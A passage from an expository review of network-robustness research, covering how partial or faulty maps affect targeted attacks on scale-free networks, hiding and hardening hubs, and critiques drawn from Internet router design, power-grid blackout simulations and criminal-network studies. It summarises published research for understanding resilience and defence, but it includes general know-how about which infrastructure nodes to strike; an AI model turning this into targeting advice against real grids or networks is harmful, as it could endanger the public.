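An attacker can overcome most of the protection from hiding nodes by also striking blindly in the unknown region. With 10% of the degrees unknown, an attacker who struck only the known region of the example network could never break it up. The best mix of targeted and blind strikes breaks it up after removing about 21% of the nodes (f_c), compared with 14% for a fully informed attack.

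Shang (2012), in *Efficient strategies for attack via partial information in scale-free networks*, studied the same division without fixing the total number of strikes. In one example with 2,000 nodes, the attacker knows the degrees of 800 and hits 720 of the other 1,200 at random. Shang reports that the damage is greatest when the attacker also hits 320 of the known nodes. This is doubtful, because removing more nodes can never enlarge the largest surviving piece, and Shang also states that damage increases with both numbers. Li and colleagues' question is more useful, because an attacker with a limited number of strikes has to choose between the two regions.

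Blind strikes work only if the attacker can reach the unknown nodes. An attacker who has a list of a network's machines but doesn't know how they are connected can strike machines on the list at random. A node that is not on the list is safe from this attack, so hiding a hub's existence gives far more protection than hiding its links.

### Disguising degrees

A defender who can't hide a node may still be able to disguise its degree. In *Enhancing structural robustness of scale-free networks by information disturbance*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2017) modelled an attacker who sees every node but ranks them by false degrees. The model draws each displayed degree at random from a range around the true one, with a width set by a precision parameter. The attacker sees the true degrees when precision is 1, while at 0 every node's range runs from the smallest degree in the network to the largest,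 so the ranking is random.

In networks of 1,000 nodes with gamma at 2.5 and a smallest degree of 2, lowering the precision from 1 to 0.8 raised f_c from 23% to 63%. Li, Wu and colleagues (2011), in *Attack Robustness of Scale-Free Networks Based on Grey Information*, had also found that less precise information about all nodes makes a scale-free network much more robust.

The gain comes mainly from nodes of medium degree. The largest hub in such a network has about 200 links. At a precision of 0.8, a node with two links can appear to have anywhere from 2 to about 42, while the largest hub still appears to have at least 160. Any hub with more than about 50 links therefore ranks above every node with two links, and the attacker removes it early. But the attacker can't distinguish a node with 10 or 20 links from the hundreds of unimportant nodes that appear to have just as many.

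The threshold f_c may exaggerate the benefit, because the network can be badly damaged before it breaks up. Wu and colleagues therefore also used a score, at most 0.5, that averages the size of the largest piece over the whole attack. In a network with a smallest degree of 4, lowering the precision to 0.8 raised this score only from 0.30 to 0.38.

They then gave the defender a limited budget, and found that disguising nodes with few links works better than disguising hubs. Suppose the defender disguises 20% of the nodes at half strength (a precision of 0.5). A hub with 200 links then appears to have between 101 and 200, so it stays near the top of the attacker's list. A node with two links appears to have between 2 and 101, so it can rank above many real hubs. The attacker therefore wastes strikes on the disguised minor nodes.

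When the total amount of disguise was limited to 5% of what would make the whole ranking random, the best plan was to lightly disguise about half of the nodes. This raised the robustness score from 0.14 to 0.29. Adding random links instead would have taken nearly 600 new links to reach the same score. In a random network, where most nodes have similar degrees, disguising the best-connected nodes worked better.

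Wu and colleagues also tested the method on maps of a power grid with 572 nodes and a fibre network with 154 nodes. With a budget of 30%, the score rose from 0.09 to 0.18 for the power grid and from 0.13 to 0.20 for the fibre network. Decoys were again the best choice.

The advantage of decoys depends on the model's assumption that a given loss of precision takes the same effort at any node. Making a node with two links look like a hub therefore takes no more effort than making a hub look slightly smaller. In practice, a convincing false hub might need many false links. The paper does not give a technical method for producing the false degrees.

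*NetCloak* (2025) describes a practical method for the related problem of sharing a network's configuration files without revealing its layout. The method adds nodes to the network, then raises the degrees of some nodes until enough of them match each high-degree node. An attacker who knows a hub's original degree then cannot identify it by that number alone. The method protects against identifying nodes in shared files, and the added nodes and links exist only in the published version of the network.

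### Hardening nodes instead of hiding them

Defenders can also make nodes harder to disable. In *On Imperfect Node Protection in Complex Communication Networks*, Xiao and Xiao modelled protection that partly fails, so that a successful strike on a protected node cuts each of its links with a fixed probability. They considered three cases:

- Every node has this protection.
- Only the top 0.5% of nodes by degree have it.
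- The top 0.5% have it, and the links between them can't be cut at all.

When every node has protection and the attacker strikes all of them, a link survives only if neither end loses it. If each node keeps a share s of its links, the probability of this is s squared, so a giant component survives when

s > 1/√(ratio − 1).

For the million-node example, s has to be above about 15%, which seems more demanding than hiding 2.3% of the nodes. Hardening leaves a larger connected piece, though, because every node is still there. If each node keeps about a quarter of its links, so that about 6% of all links survive, the giant component holds roughly 4% of all nodes. If 6% of the nodes are hidden instead and the attacker removes the rest, only 0.24% of all nodes stay connected.

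Xiao and Xiao also simulated attacks on the same Internet model and on the much larger router map described earlier. The table gives f_c when each strike on a protected node cuts 80% of its links on average. A network again counts as broken when its largest piece falls to 5% of the original size.

| Protection | f_c, Internet model | f_c, router map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 14% |
| Top 0.5% of nodes | 46.4% | 19.8% |
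| Top 0.5%, and all links between them | 55.6% | 22.9% |
| All nodes | 60.3% | 48.9% |

In the Internet model, the top 0.5% of nodes is 32 nodes, which hold 28% of all link ends. After losing 80% of their links, they still have about 1,390 between them, nearly as many as the single largest hub. Partially protecting these 32 nodes raised f_c to 46.4%, whereas completely hiding the largest hub raised it to about 29%. The unprotected thresholds differ slightly between the two experiments, but the results suggest that partially protecting several hubs can protect a network better than completely hiding one.

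On the router map, the top 0.5% of nodes hold only about 11% of the link ends, so protecting them helps much less. Xiao and Xiao conclude that networks like this also need many ordinary nodes to be protected, even if only weakly.

As with hiding, a protected network can pass the test for a giant component when very little of it is still connected. In simulations of scale-free networks with 10,000 nodes, protecting the links between hubs sometimes raised the theoretical threshold close to 1, but for most of the attack the largest connected piece was not much larger than when every node had weak protection. The few protected hubs were enough to keep the test's ratio above 2 after most other nodes had become disconnected.

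Hardening a hub protects it even when the attacker has a perfect map, because a strike won't cut all its links. A hidden hub has no such protection once the attacker finds it.

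## The view that a map of connections is the wrong knowledge

Hiding or hardening hubs makes sense only if the hubs hold the system together. Some engineers and operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan how systems should run, argue that hubs often don't. In their view, even a perfect map of links shows little about where a real system is weak, because weakness depends on how much each part can carry, how much it carries now and how hard it is to disable.

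### Hubs at the edge of the Internet

Two networks can have identical degrees but very different weak points. For example, both could have 16 nodes and 15 links, with one hub with five links, five junctions with three links each and ten users with one link each.

- In the first network, the hub is in the middle. It links to all five junctions, and each junction serves two users.
- In the second network, the junctions form a row and the hub hangs off one end, where it serves four users. The junctions serve the other six, one each and two at the far end.

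Removing the hub splits the first network into five pieces of three nodes. In the second network, it cuts off the hub's four users and leaves the other 11 nodes connected. Removing the second junction in the row, which has only three links, does the most damage there, splitting the network into two pieces of seven nodes and one isolated user. An attacker who knew only the degrees would remove the hub in both cases.

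Most of the thresholds so far rest on a condition for a giant component that assumes links fall at random once the degrees are fixed. Random wiring tends to put hubs in the middle. Li, Alderson and colleagues (2004), in *A First-Principles Approach to Understanding the Internet's Router-level Topology*, argue that the Internet's routers look more like a network with its hubs near the edge.

Their main reason is that a router can process only so much traffic, which it must divide among its links. One top-end router on sale in 2002 could run 15 links at 10 gigabits per second, for a total of 150, or 120 links at 0.1 gigabits per second, for a total of 12. Long-distance links are also expensive, so providers combine the traffic of many users near where they live and send it onward over a few fast links. Routers with many links therefore belong at the edge of the network, where they collect slow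 connections, and the core needs routers with few links. In Abilene, then the backbone network for US universities, the core routers had between 5 and 12 connections each.

Li, Alderson and colleagues then compared five networks of roughly 1,000 nodes with the same degree distribution and limits on router capacity. They calculated the most traffic each could carry if every pair of edge routers exchanged data in proportion to the demand at both ends.

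| Network | Most traffic carried (gigabits per second) |
|---|---|
| Grown by adding nodes that favour well-connected neighbours | 11.9 |
| Wired at random, given the degrees | 16.4 |
| Badly designed, with a chain of routers as its core | 18.6 |
| Modelled on Abilene | 395 |
| Designed around a mesh of fast routers with few links | 1,130 |

The two randomly built networks performed worst because their central hubs reached capacity and left the other routers underused. No provider would build such a network, so Li, Alderson and colleagues conclude that models of this kind can't represent the physical Internet.

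In *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005) tested what happens when routers fail by removing about a fifth of them, in order of the damage caused, and rerouting the traffic after each loss. One network had its hubs, the routers with the most links, in the core. It carried 4.9 gigabits per second when intact and was fragile when it lost its hubs. A second network, whose routers had the same numbers of links but whose hubs were at the edge, carried 576 gigabits per second. Losing one of its hubs disconnected only that hub's low-bandwidth users. Its most damaging losses were core routers with few links, but it coped well even with those, and after heavy damage it still carried more traffic than the first network did intact.

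Doyle and colleagues also explain why network theorists had overlooked such designs. They score a network by multiplying the degrees at the two ends of each link and adding up the products, so the total is high when hubs link to other hubs. In the 16-node examples, the total is 105 with the hub in the middle and 89 with the hub at the end. Divided by the highest possible total, the score is 1 for their network with a hub core, 0.61 for a typical randomly grown network and 0.34 for the network with its hubs at the edge. Random growth almost never produces a score that low, so a theory of randomly wired networks leaves out the ones engineers would choose.

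Li, Alderson and colleagues make this argument about physical routers. They do not extend it to the Web or to maps whose nodes are whole networks, which include the Internet map that Albert and colleagues attacked and the Internet model that Xiao and Xiao used. Degrees alone may not determine robustness on those maps either. *Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology* compared three of them with rewired versions and found that the distribution of degrees was not enough to determine how well a network withstood cascading failures.

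A node on such a map may also be hard to remove all at once. Alderson, Doyle and Willinger (2019), in *Lessons from “A first-principles approach to understanding the Internet’s router-level topology”*, point out that a popular website, which is a hub on a map of the Web, runs on many servers in different places. An attacker would have to bring down all of them. The same is presumably true of a node that represents a whole network of routers.

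Removing parts of a network may be the wrong kind of damage to study. According to Doyle and colleagues, the Internet tolerates the loss of parts by design, but it is fragile when parts keep working and do the wrong thing. For example, a false routing announcement can make a popular website unreachable while every router and link still works. A map of links does not show this weakness.

The evidence for the router-level argument is mostly indirect. It comes from small models the critics designed and from an academic network that published its layout, because commercial providers keep theirs secret. *Understanding Internet topology* adds data from one large commercial provider, which also fit the argument. The hardware limits date from the early 2000s, and Li, Alderson and colleagues expected manufacturers to raise them. The trade-off remains with faster routers, since a router with more links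 still has less capacity for each.

### Hubs that come from the mapping

The router map in *Network Science* breaks up when it loses the best-connected 16% of its nodes, which seems to contradict the critics. Part of the explanation may be how researchers make such maps. Nobody can get a list of links from a router, so most studies use traceroute, a tool that records the routers a packet passes on its way to a destination. Researchers then combine many such paths into a map, often from only a few starting points.

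Suppose six routers all link to one another, so each has five links. Someone at one of them traces the paths to the other five. Every packet takes the direct link, so the map misses the other ten links and shows one hub with five links and five routers with one link each.

Achlioptas, Kempe and colleagues, in *On the Bias of Traceroute Sampling*, proved that this happens in a broad class of large random networks. Links near the starting point are more likely to appear on the map, so nearby nodes keep most of their links and distant nodes lose most of theirs. Even if every node has the same degree, the share of nodes that appear to have k links falls roughly as 1/k. Clauset and Moore, in *Traceroute sampling makes random graphs appear to have power law degree distributions*, found the same 1/k pattern in random networks for k up to about the true average degree.

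An attacker who used such a map would attack the routers nearest to the computer that made it, which may be no better than choosing at random. The bias also affects networks that really are scale-free. Achlioptas and colleagues cite numerical work in which traceroute maps gave too low a value of gamma, which makes large hubs look more common than they are.

But the sampling can only miss links, not add them, so something else must explain a router that appears to have hundreds. One possibility is that the router really is a hub and sits at the edge of the network. Another, which Li, Alderson and colleagues raise, is that shared equipment makes routers look directly connected when they aren't. The bias also shrinks as mapping improves. *Bias reduction in traceroute sampling* (2007) notes that the false pattern arises when there are too few starting points and destinations, and that maps of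 whole networks can also draw on registration databases and routing tables.

### Power grids

The limits of a link map are easier to see in a power grid, where physical laws determine how current flows. Suppose a town draws 90 megawatts over three identical lines, 30 on each, and one line fails. The other two now carry 45 each. If each can carry 50, nobody loses power. If each can carry only 40, both switch off and the whole town loses power. The map of links is the same in both cases, and after the first failure it shows two of the three lines remaining.

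Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how much this matters. They used data on 40 areas of the grid in the eastern United States, with 336 to 1,473 nodes each, and a standard test network of 300 nodes. From each they removed up to ten nodes and measured the damage in three ways:

- Path length is the average distance between nodes.
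- Connectivity loss is the average share of generators that a node can no longer reach.
- Blackout size is the amount of demand cut off in a simulation of cascading failure.

The first two measures need little more than the map. The simulation recalculates the flow on every line after each failure, disconnects overloaded lines and repeats until no line is overloaded. If the grid splits, it adjusts the generators in each part and then cuts demand until supply and demand match.

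The nodes to remove were chosen at random, by highest degree, by highest betweenness, or by the most or least power passing through them. Removing the ten nodes with the most power passing through them caused an average blackout of 72%, although ten nodes are about 1.4% of an average area. Random removal caused 20%, and removing the nodes with the least power caused 5%.

For individual simulations, the correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size was 0.477, so one measure accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the other. The correlation ranged from 0.138 for attacks that removed nodes by betweenness to 0.621 for attacks that removed them by degree. Connectivity loss roughly predicted the smallest blackout that might follow, but many simulations in which it stayed below 10% ended in very large blackouts.

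The worst attack also depended on the measure. The attack on high-betweenness nodes was worst by path length, the attack on high-degree nodes by connectivity loss, and the attack on the nodes that carry the most power by blackout size. Hines and colleagues describe a similar conflict between earlier studies. Wang and Rong used a model based on connections to argue that attacking lightly loaded nodes could cause disproportionately large failures, while another team reached the opposite conclusion from similar data. The 5% average blackout supports the second team's conclusion.

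Hines and colleagues conclude that measures of connection can mislead when analysts rely on them alone, but their results suggest that simple maps are still useful. Removing nodes by degree, betweenness or power did more harm than random removal on all three measures of damage, and they recommend protecting substations that rank high on degree, betweenness or power. An attacker with only a map of links would therefore do much better than chance, but would not find the worst attack or know how large the blackout would be.

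Their simulation was itself an approximation that treated the power flow equations as linear. LaRocca, Johansson and colleagues (2013), in *Topological Performance Measures as Surrogates for Physical Flow Models*, used the full equations as their standard. They took a test grid with 24 nodes and 38 lines, removed its nodes or lines in 1,000 random orders, and checked how well nine simpler measures predicted the share of demand the grid could no longer meet.

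Measures that used only the map had the largest errors when nodes failed. One such measure, the size of the largest connected piece, can fall sharply when a grid splits in two, even if each half has enough generators to supply itself. Two measures that used a little more information had errors much closer to those of the linear approximation, which also made errors, than to those of the map-only measures. The first adds up the demand at places with no route to a source of power. The second sends each source's output through the network until it runs out, ignoring the physical laws that determine which lines the current takes.

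LaRocca and colleagues warn that a simple measure can be right on average and badly wrong about a particular failure. Planners care about the average over many storms, but an attacker needs to know what one particular plan will do. The study covers a single small grid, with random losses and no cascades, so it can't show whether simple measures would identify the worst deliberate attack.

### What a hub costs to remove

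The removal threshold f_c counts every node as one removal, whether it has one link or a thousand. Ren, Gleinig and colleagues (2017), in *Underestimated cost of targeted attacks on complex networks*, assume instead that removing a node takes effort proportional to the number of links removed with it. They score an attack by the size of the giant component, averaged over every share of links removed from none to all, so a lower score means a more effective attack.

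| Network | Average degree | Score, random removal | Score, highest degree first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free model, gamma 3.5 | 2.4 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Power grid | 2.7 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Internet, whole networks | 3.9 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Scale-free model, gamma 2.5 | 4.7 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Links between political blogs | 27.4 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

On the two sparsest networks in the table, removing hubs first still works better than removing nodes at random. It makes almost no difference on the Internet map and is much worse on the blogs. More elaborate ways of choosing nodes did not beat random removal on the Internet map either.

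In the first section's scale-free example, a fully informed attacker has to remove 5.6% of the nodes, which have 38% of the link ends. A link survives only if both its ends do, so the attack destroys about 62% of all links. The attack therefore needs a much larger budget when it is measured in links. Random removal would need to destroy even more, nearly every link in a large network of this kind. Ren and colleagues' score can hide this advantage of the targeted attack, because it gives as much weight to small budgets as to the point where the network breaks up.

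This argument depends on whether the cost of removing a node rises in proportion to its degree. That is plausible if the attacker has to break each connection separately, as with trading relationships. It doesn't fit vaccination, where a dose costs the same for someone with 100 contacts as for someone with one, so the results on acquaintance immunization stand. Many physical systems probably lie in between, since a large hub may be better protected without being a hundred times harder to disable than a node with a hundredth of its links. An attacker who can cut single links can also leave many of a hub's links alone, because they do little to connect the network. Ren and colleagues found it much cheaper to cut only the links that hold the network together.

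### Why there may be no most important element

The most damaging pair of losses may not include the most damaging single loss. When it doesn't, no ranked list can be right for every size of attack, though attack and defence plans often start from one.

Suppose a power station supplies two towns. Town X needs 10 units and has two lines, B and C, which can carry 6 units each. Town Y needs 5 units and has one line, A, which can carry 20.

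| Lines lost | Units not delivered |
|---|---|
| A | 5 |
| B or C | 4 |
| A and B, or A and C | 9 |
| B and C | 10 |

The worst single loss is A, but the worst pair is B and C. An attacker who removed the most important line, recalculated and removed the next would take A and then B, missing the worst pair. The best defence also depends on the number of strikes. If the defender can make one line invulnerable and expects one strike, protecting A limits the loss to 4 units, compared with 5 if B is protected. If the defender expects two strikes, protecting B limits the loss to 9, compared with 10 if A is protected.

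The reason is that B and C back each other up. Losing one of them reduces Town X's supply by only 4 units, because the other still delivers 6, but losing the second removes those 6 as well. A list that scores each line separately can't record this. Scoring every combination quickly becomes a large task, since a network with 100 lines has 4,950 pairs and about 75 million sets of five.

A map of links also doesn't show which line matters most in the simplest case. If Town X needed 12 units instead of 10, losing B or C would reduce delivery by 6 units, and A would no longer be the worst single loss. Capacity alone doesn't identify the most important line either, as A has more than three times the capacity of B but carries less than it could. David Alderson, an operations researcher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives a seven-node example in which the link with the largest capacity, 100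 units, carries nothing in the flow shown (Alderson 2024).

Alderson, Brown and Carlyle (2015), in *Operational Models of Infrastructure Resilience*, propose measuring the importance of components by modelling how an operator would run the system without them. The table above applies this method to the example by showing how much the power station could still deliver after each combination of losses.

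### A map that includes loads

Most of these objections apply only to maps that show nothing but links. *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* recommends adding the capacity of each router and link to maps of the Internet, and a map with loads, capacities and removal costs would also answer most of the criticism about power grids and attack costs. An attacker or defender could use such a map to compare combinations of targets, but not to produce a reliable ranked list, since ranking fails in the two-town example even when every load and capacity is known. Even rough additions may help a lot. On LaRocca and colleagues' test grid, knowing the supply and demand at each node removed much of the error, which resembles the earlier finding that a little knowledge of degrees brings most of the gain.

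The extra data are harder to get than the links. Hines and colleagues got their grid data through a US regulator's process for requesting sensitive information, and the physical locations had been removed. Internet providers treat their layouts as trade secrets. An operator knows the loads on its own system, so hiding them from an attacker may be more practical than hiding a hub that anyone can see. AI tools for grid analysis would lack the loads too, unless they could infer them from public data.

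Operators don't have a complete picture either. Alderson (2025), in *Resilience in Infrastructure Systems*, argues that no single vantage point shows a whole infrastructure system, that some dependencies will always stay hidden, and that detailed computer replicas are of limited use because they go out of date. He wants planners to put more effort into adapting during a crisis and less into cataloguing what they own. An attacker has the same problem, because the plan depends on loads that change by the hour. An operator can watch the loads change, but an attacker using last month's loads may strike a line that now has plenty of spare capacity around it.

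## Which gaps in the map weaken an attack

Missing nodes can weaken an attack more than errors in a map's links, because an attacker can still strike a hub whose degree is misjudged but not one that is missing from the map. In Gallos and Liu's models, some attackers who know little about degrees break up a network almost as easily as a fully informed attacker does. But when Xiao and Xiao gave an attacker a map of the Internet that lacked only the largest hub, the attacker had to remove about ten times as many nodes. The distinction between link errors and missing nodes reconciles the first two views, which seem to contradict each other even when loads are left aside.

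### Wrong links and very large hubs

Melchionna, Caloca and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Imperfect Information on Network Attack*, tested only the effect of wrong links. They built random and scale-free networks of 2,500 nodes with an average degree of 4, and made a faulty copy of each by deleting some true links at random and adding false links between random pairs of nodes. The attacker removed the top-ranked node on the faulty copy, then ranked the remaining nodes again. After each removal, they measured the giant component of the true network. They averaged the results over 50 networks and compared rankings by degree, betweenness and "dynamical importance", a measure based on the whole network's pattern of links.

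In the scale-free networks, where gamma was about 2.06, deleting a quarter of the links from the attacker's map and adding the same number of false ones made little difference. With 75% of the links deleted and as many false links added as there had been true ones, the attack still worked about as well as one planned on the true network until the giant component had shrunk to about half of all nodes. After that, the errors slowed the attack, but it still needed far fewer removals than an attack on a random network.

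On the worst of these maps, a hub with 400 links keeps about 100 of them and a node with four links keeps about one. Each node also gains an average of four false links, so the hub appears to have about 104 links and the four-link node about five. Random deletion shrinks all degrees in roughly the same proportion, and random addition doesn't create false hubs because even the node that gains the most false links gets only about a dozen.

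The ranking becomes unreliable for nodes with fewer links. A node with 40 links appears to have about 14, which is about the highest count that chance gives any minor node. In a network with these degrees, only about 30 of the 2,500 nodes have 40 links or more, but they hold about 39% of all link ends. According to the same kind of equations as in the section on hidden nodes, removing those 30 shrinks the giant component from about 89% of the network to about 50%. Melchionna and colleagues found that errors begin to matter at roughly this point, because the attacker has run out of hubs that stand out.

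*Robustness of Network Measures to Link Errors* (2013) found the same limit in another way. Across all nodes, false links distorted scores such as degree and betweenness much less in scale-free networks than in random ones. Scale-free networks lost that advantage when the comparison covered only which nodes were in the top 10%. In a network like the one above, the top 10% includes nodes with only about six links, so a few false links are enough to move a minor node above them.

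Hubs have to be very large to keep map errors from weakening an attack. Otsuka and Tsugawa (2019), in *Robustness of network attack strategies against node sampling and link errors*, repeated the test on a map of 22,963 of the networks that make up the Internet. With 30% of the links missing and as many false links added, the attack worked as well as it did on the true map. Errors weakened the attack on a file-sharing network and the standard scale-free model, although both have hubs. Their largest hubs are much smaller than those on the Internet map, so fewer nodes have enough links to stand out despite the errors.

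### Wrong links where hubs are rare

In random networks, Melchionna and colleagues found that errors did more harm, and that missing links hurt the attack much more than the same number of false ones. Part of the reason is that missing links do more to weaken the correlation between the true degrees and those on the map. If a share x of the links is missing, the correlation is √(1 − x). If the same number of false links is added instead, it is 1/√(1 + x), which is always higher. At 25% the two values are 0.87 and 0.89, and at 75% they are 0.50 and 0.76.

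A difference of 0.02 is too small to explain the results at 25%. Another likely cause is that a map with missing links falls apart sooner than the real network does. Once the map has fallen apart, betweenness and similar measures give the attacker little guidance, even though the real network still holds together. For networks without hubs, Melchionna and colleagues therefore recommend including doubtful links in the map, even if some are false.

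In *Consistent Identification of Top-K Nodes in Noisy Networks*, Shen and Kolaczyk (2026) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that false links usually do more damage than missing ones. But they compare error rates per pair of nodes, and a sparse network has far more unlinked pairs than linked ones. A network of 2,500 nodes with an average degree of 4 has 5,000 links and about 3.1 million unlinked pairs. If 1% of the links are missing, the map lacks 50 of them. If 1% of the unlinked pairs appear as links, the map gains about 31,000 false ones, six times the number of real links. Which error matters more in practice depends on how the mapmaker works. A method that tests every possible pair can produce many false links, while the errors in a record of observed contacts are mostly missing links.

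Shen and Kolaczyk also work out when a faulty map still identifies the k nodes with the highest degrees. Roughly, the gap in true degree between the last node on the list and the next one has to exceed

√(2 ln n) · s / (1 − x − y),

where n is the number of nodes, s is the random spread in the next node's degree on the map, x is the share of real links that are missing, and y is the share of unlinked pairs that appear as links.

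For the worst map used by Melchionna and colleagues, x is 0.75 and y is about 0.0016. If the second-largest hub has 200 links, s is about 6.4, and the largest hub needs a lead of about 100 links to reliably rank first. A hub with 400 links easily exceeds that lead. In a random network of the same size, the best-connected node would need a lead of about 39 links, but it has only about 12 links in total.

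In growing networks where new nodes favour well-connected ones, the top few hubs provably stay identifiable even if the map is missing a large, fixed share of the links, as long as the rate of false links falls as the network grows. In large, dense random networks, even modest errors in the map make a list of the top nodes miss at least half of the true ones on average.

### Missing nodes

Missing nodes weaken an attack more than missing links do, because better ranking can't make up for them. Booker (2012), in *The effects of observation errors on the attack vulnerability of complex networks*, compared missing nodes, false nodes, missing links and false links on networks of 100 nodes with about five links each. Booker planned each attack on a faulty map and carried it out on the true network, using 1,000 pairs of networks for each combination of settings.

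Wrong links weakened the attack until it did no better than random removal, but they mattered less as the attack grew, because a large enough attack hits the key nodes anyway. Missing nodes weakened even small attacks, and the harm did not fade in large ones. The attack eventually did worse than random removal. False nodes mattered least. They wasted some strikes, but they also gave the attacker more strikes, because Booker set the size of an attack as a share of the nodes on the map, and false nodes added to that number.

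Yeung, Di Clemente and Lambiotte (2025), in *Garbage in garbage out*, tested missing and false data on four real criminal networks. These were a 28-member New York cocaine ring, the 17-member group behind the Madrid train bombings, a 54-member London youth gang and a 139-member network of the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia. They ranked members in nine ways, from simple degree to a machine-learning method.

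Their score is the area under the curve that plots the largest piece's size against the share of members removed. Like Wu and colleagues' robustness score, it averages that size over the whole attack, so a lower score means the network falls apart sooner. With complete maps, the average score was 0.108 for the cocaine ring and 0.332 for the 'Ndrangheta mafia network, so the largest piece held on average about 11% of the ring and 33% of the mafia network.

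Yeung and colleagues attribute the difference to centralization. Judging from their figures, one member of the cocaine ring was linked to about 24 of the other 27, so removing that person does most of the damage. Density probably matters too. Members of the cocaine ring have about three links each on average, but members of the 'Ndrangheta network have about 21, so losing one of them seldom cuts off anyone else.

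They then hid a random share of the members and ranked the rest, running 1,000 simulations for each method and level of missing data. The score rose almost in a straight line as more members were hidden. For the 'Ndrangheta it rose by about 0.07 for every 10% of members hidden, so hiding 20% would raise it from 0.33 to about 0.47. They conclude that a gap of this size can badly weaken even the leading methods, and that breaking up the more resilient networks requires near-complete knowledge.

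The straight line probably follows from the set-up. An attacker who sees nobody removes nobody, which gives a score of 1, and a line from 0.332 to 1 has almost exactly the measured slope. On this evidence, small networks have no range in which knowing only some of the members is nearly as good as knowing all of them. The average can also combine two very different outcomes. If a random 20% of the cocaine ring is missing from the map, the central member has a one in five chance of being missing. The attack fails badly in that case, but otherwise it can still remove that member.

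A test of false data kept every member on the map and added, deleted or rewired links for some of them. One wrong link per person made little difference. With two wrong links for every member, the score rose by about 0.06 for the cocaine ring and by less than 0.01 for the London gang. For the ring, two false links each would add about 56 links to the 40 real ones, so the attack still worked with a map on which most links were false. The result for the gang is less informative because its members have about 12 links each, so two more change little.

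A map that lacks 20% of the nodes also lacks about 36% of the links, because a link appears only if both its ends do. The missing links can't be the main reason the attack weakens, since attacks on scale-free networks still worked with 75% of the links missing from the map when every node was on it. The larger problem is that the attacker can't target the missing nodes. Neither Booker nor Yeung and colleagues let the attacker discover new nodes during the attack, which is how Rosenblatt and colleagues' most robust vaccination method recovered from the gaps in its map.

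Ficara, Cavallaro and colleagues (2021), in *Criminal networks analysis in missing data scenarios through graph distances*, found a similar contrast in nine networks of mafia groups, street gangs and other criminal organizations. On a scale where 1 means two maps are identical, deleting 2% of the links at random left a similarity of about 0.8, while deleting all the links of 2% of the people left about 0.2. The scale measures how much the map changes, though, and a map can change a lot without changing which people an attacker would choose. The people whose links were deleted also stayed on the map as isolated nodes, so an attacker could still have struck them at random.

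### Gaps that do not fall at random

Most of these experiments choose the missing nodes at random, but real mapmakers are more likely to miss some nodes than others, which can help the attacker. Otsuka and Tsugawa compared random samples of nodes with samples built by following links outward from nodes already found. Random samples ruined the attack on all four of their networks. On the Internet map, link-following samples that covered 30% of the nodes gave almost the same result as the full map. Following links finds hubs early because many links lead to them, so the missing 70% are mostly minor nodes. On the standard scale-free model and on a model in which nodes link only to others nearby, link-following samples weakened the attack considerably, though less than random samples did.

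Incomplete maps did less harm when Otsuka and Tsugawa simulated a virus and used the map to choose which nodes to immunize. On the Internet map, two of the link-following methods protected the network about as well as a complete map after sampling 10% of the nodes. The size of the giant component shows how far a virus could spread in the worst case, whereas the simulated outbreaks started at a random node and often stayed small.

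The map can also be missing hubs or their links. Ficara and colleagues explain that police usually start from a few central suspects and work outward, which resembles a link-following sample. But police don't follow every contact, and if they fail to tap a central person's phone, that person may look unimportant or not appear at all. Prosecutors with limited resources may also concentrate on the groups that are easiest to build a case against and leave whole groups off the map.

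False links can be systematic too. In two of the networks, Ficara and colleagues linked everyone who attended the same meeting or took part in the same attack. They warn that this may greatly overstate the real contacts. These false links cluster and can raise a whole group of minor people in the ranking, which random false links almost never do.

Some people are on the map but look unimportant because most of their links are missing. *Estimating Peer Effects Using Partial Network Data* (2025) used a statistical model to fill in the missing links of a social network and found that some people with very few observed links were highly central. A policy aimed at the most central people on the observed map would have picked the wrong ones. If the attacker has few strikes, such a hub is almost as safe as one missing from the map.

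The table brings the cases together.

| Gap in the map | Network | Effect on the attack | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random wrong links, all nodes listed | Large, with very large hubs | Little effect until the hubs are gone | Melchionna and colleagues; Otsuka and Tsugawa |
| Random wrong links, all nodes listed | Large, with few or no hubs | Weaker as errors grow; missing links hurt more than the same number of false ones | Melchionna and colleagues |
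| Random wrong links, all nodes listed | Small criminal networks | Little effect unless most members' links are wrong | Yeung and colleagues |
| Nodes missing at random | Small networks | Weaker roughly in proportion to the share missing | Yeung and colleagues; Booker |
| Nodes missing at random | Large, with very large hubs | Much weaker, because some hubs escape | Otsuka and Tsugawa |
| Mostly minor nodes missing, after following links | Large, with very large hubs | Little effect if the map covers 30% of nodes | Otsuka and Tsugawa |
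| Largest hub missing | Internet model | f_c rises from about 3% to about 30% | Xiao and Xiao |

### Finding out which case applies

An analyst who has only the faulty map can still estimate how far to trust its ranking of nodes. *Estimating the sensitivity of centrality measures w.r.t. measurement errors* (Martin and Niemeyer, 2017) proposes adding the same kind of error to the map again. If about 30% of the real links are probably missing, the analyst deletes another 30% at random and checks how often two nodes swap places in the ranking. If few do, the original errors probably didn't change the ranking much either.

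On real networks, this worked much better than trying to repair the map by adding random links. Most random links join two minor nodes, which makes the hubs stand out less than they really do. Martin and Niemeyer's measure covers all pairs of nodes, but an attacker or defender would do better to check whether the top 1% of nodes stays the same, since those are attacked first.

The test requires an estimate of the error rate, which an analyst can get by comparing independent maps of the same network. The test also can't measure the effect of missing nodes, because damaging the map further doesn't restore them.

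A defender who can inspect some real connections could check for missing nodes by choosing links at random and looking up whether the nodes at their ends are on the map. This works better than choosing nodes at random because it finds missing nodes in proportion to their degree. The largest hub in Xiao and Xiao's Internet model is one node in 6,470, so a random check of 100 nodes would almost certainly miss it. But the hub has 1,458 of the model's 25,120 link ends, so a check of 100 random link ends would find it about six times. If all 100 led to nodes already on the map, the missing nodes would probably hold less than about 3% of all link ends. That would rule out a missing hub of this size, but not a smaller one. The check needs a source of links that includes the hub's connections, so it would miss a hub whose connections are hidden from every source.

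## Whether hubs can stay hidden from someone who looks for them

In Xiao and Xiao's study, f_c rose about tenfold when the attacker overlooked the largest hub of the Internet model, but the attacker never searched for missing nodes. A search would probably have succeeded, because every neighbour of a hub holds evidence that the hub exists.

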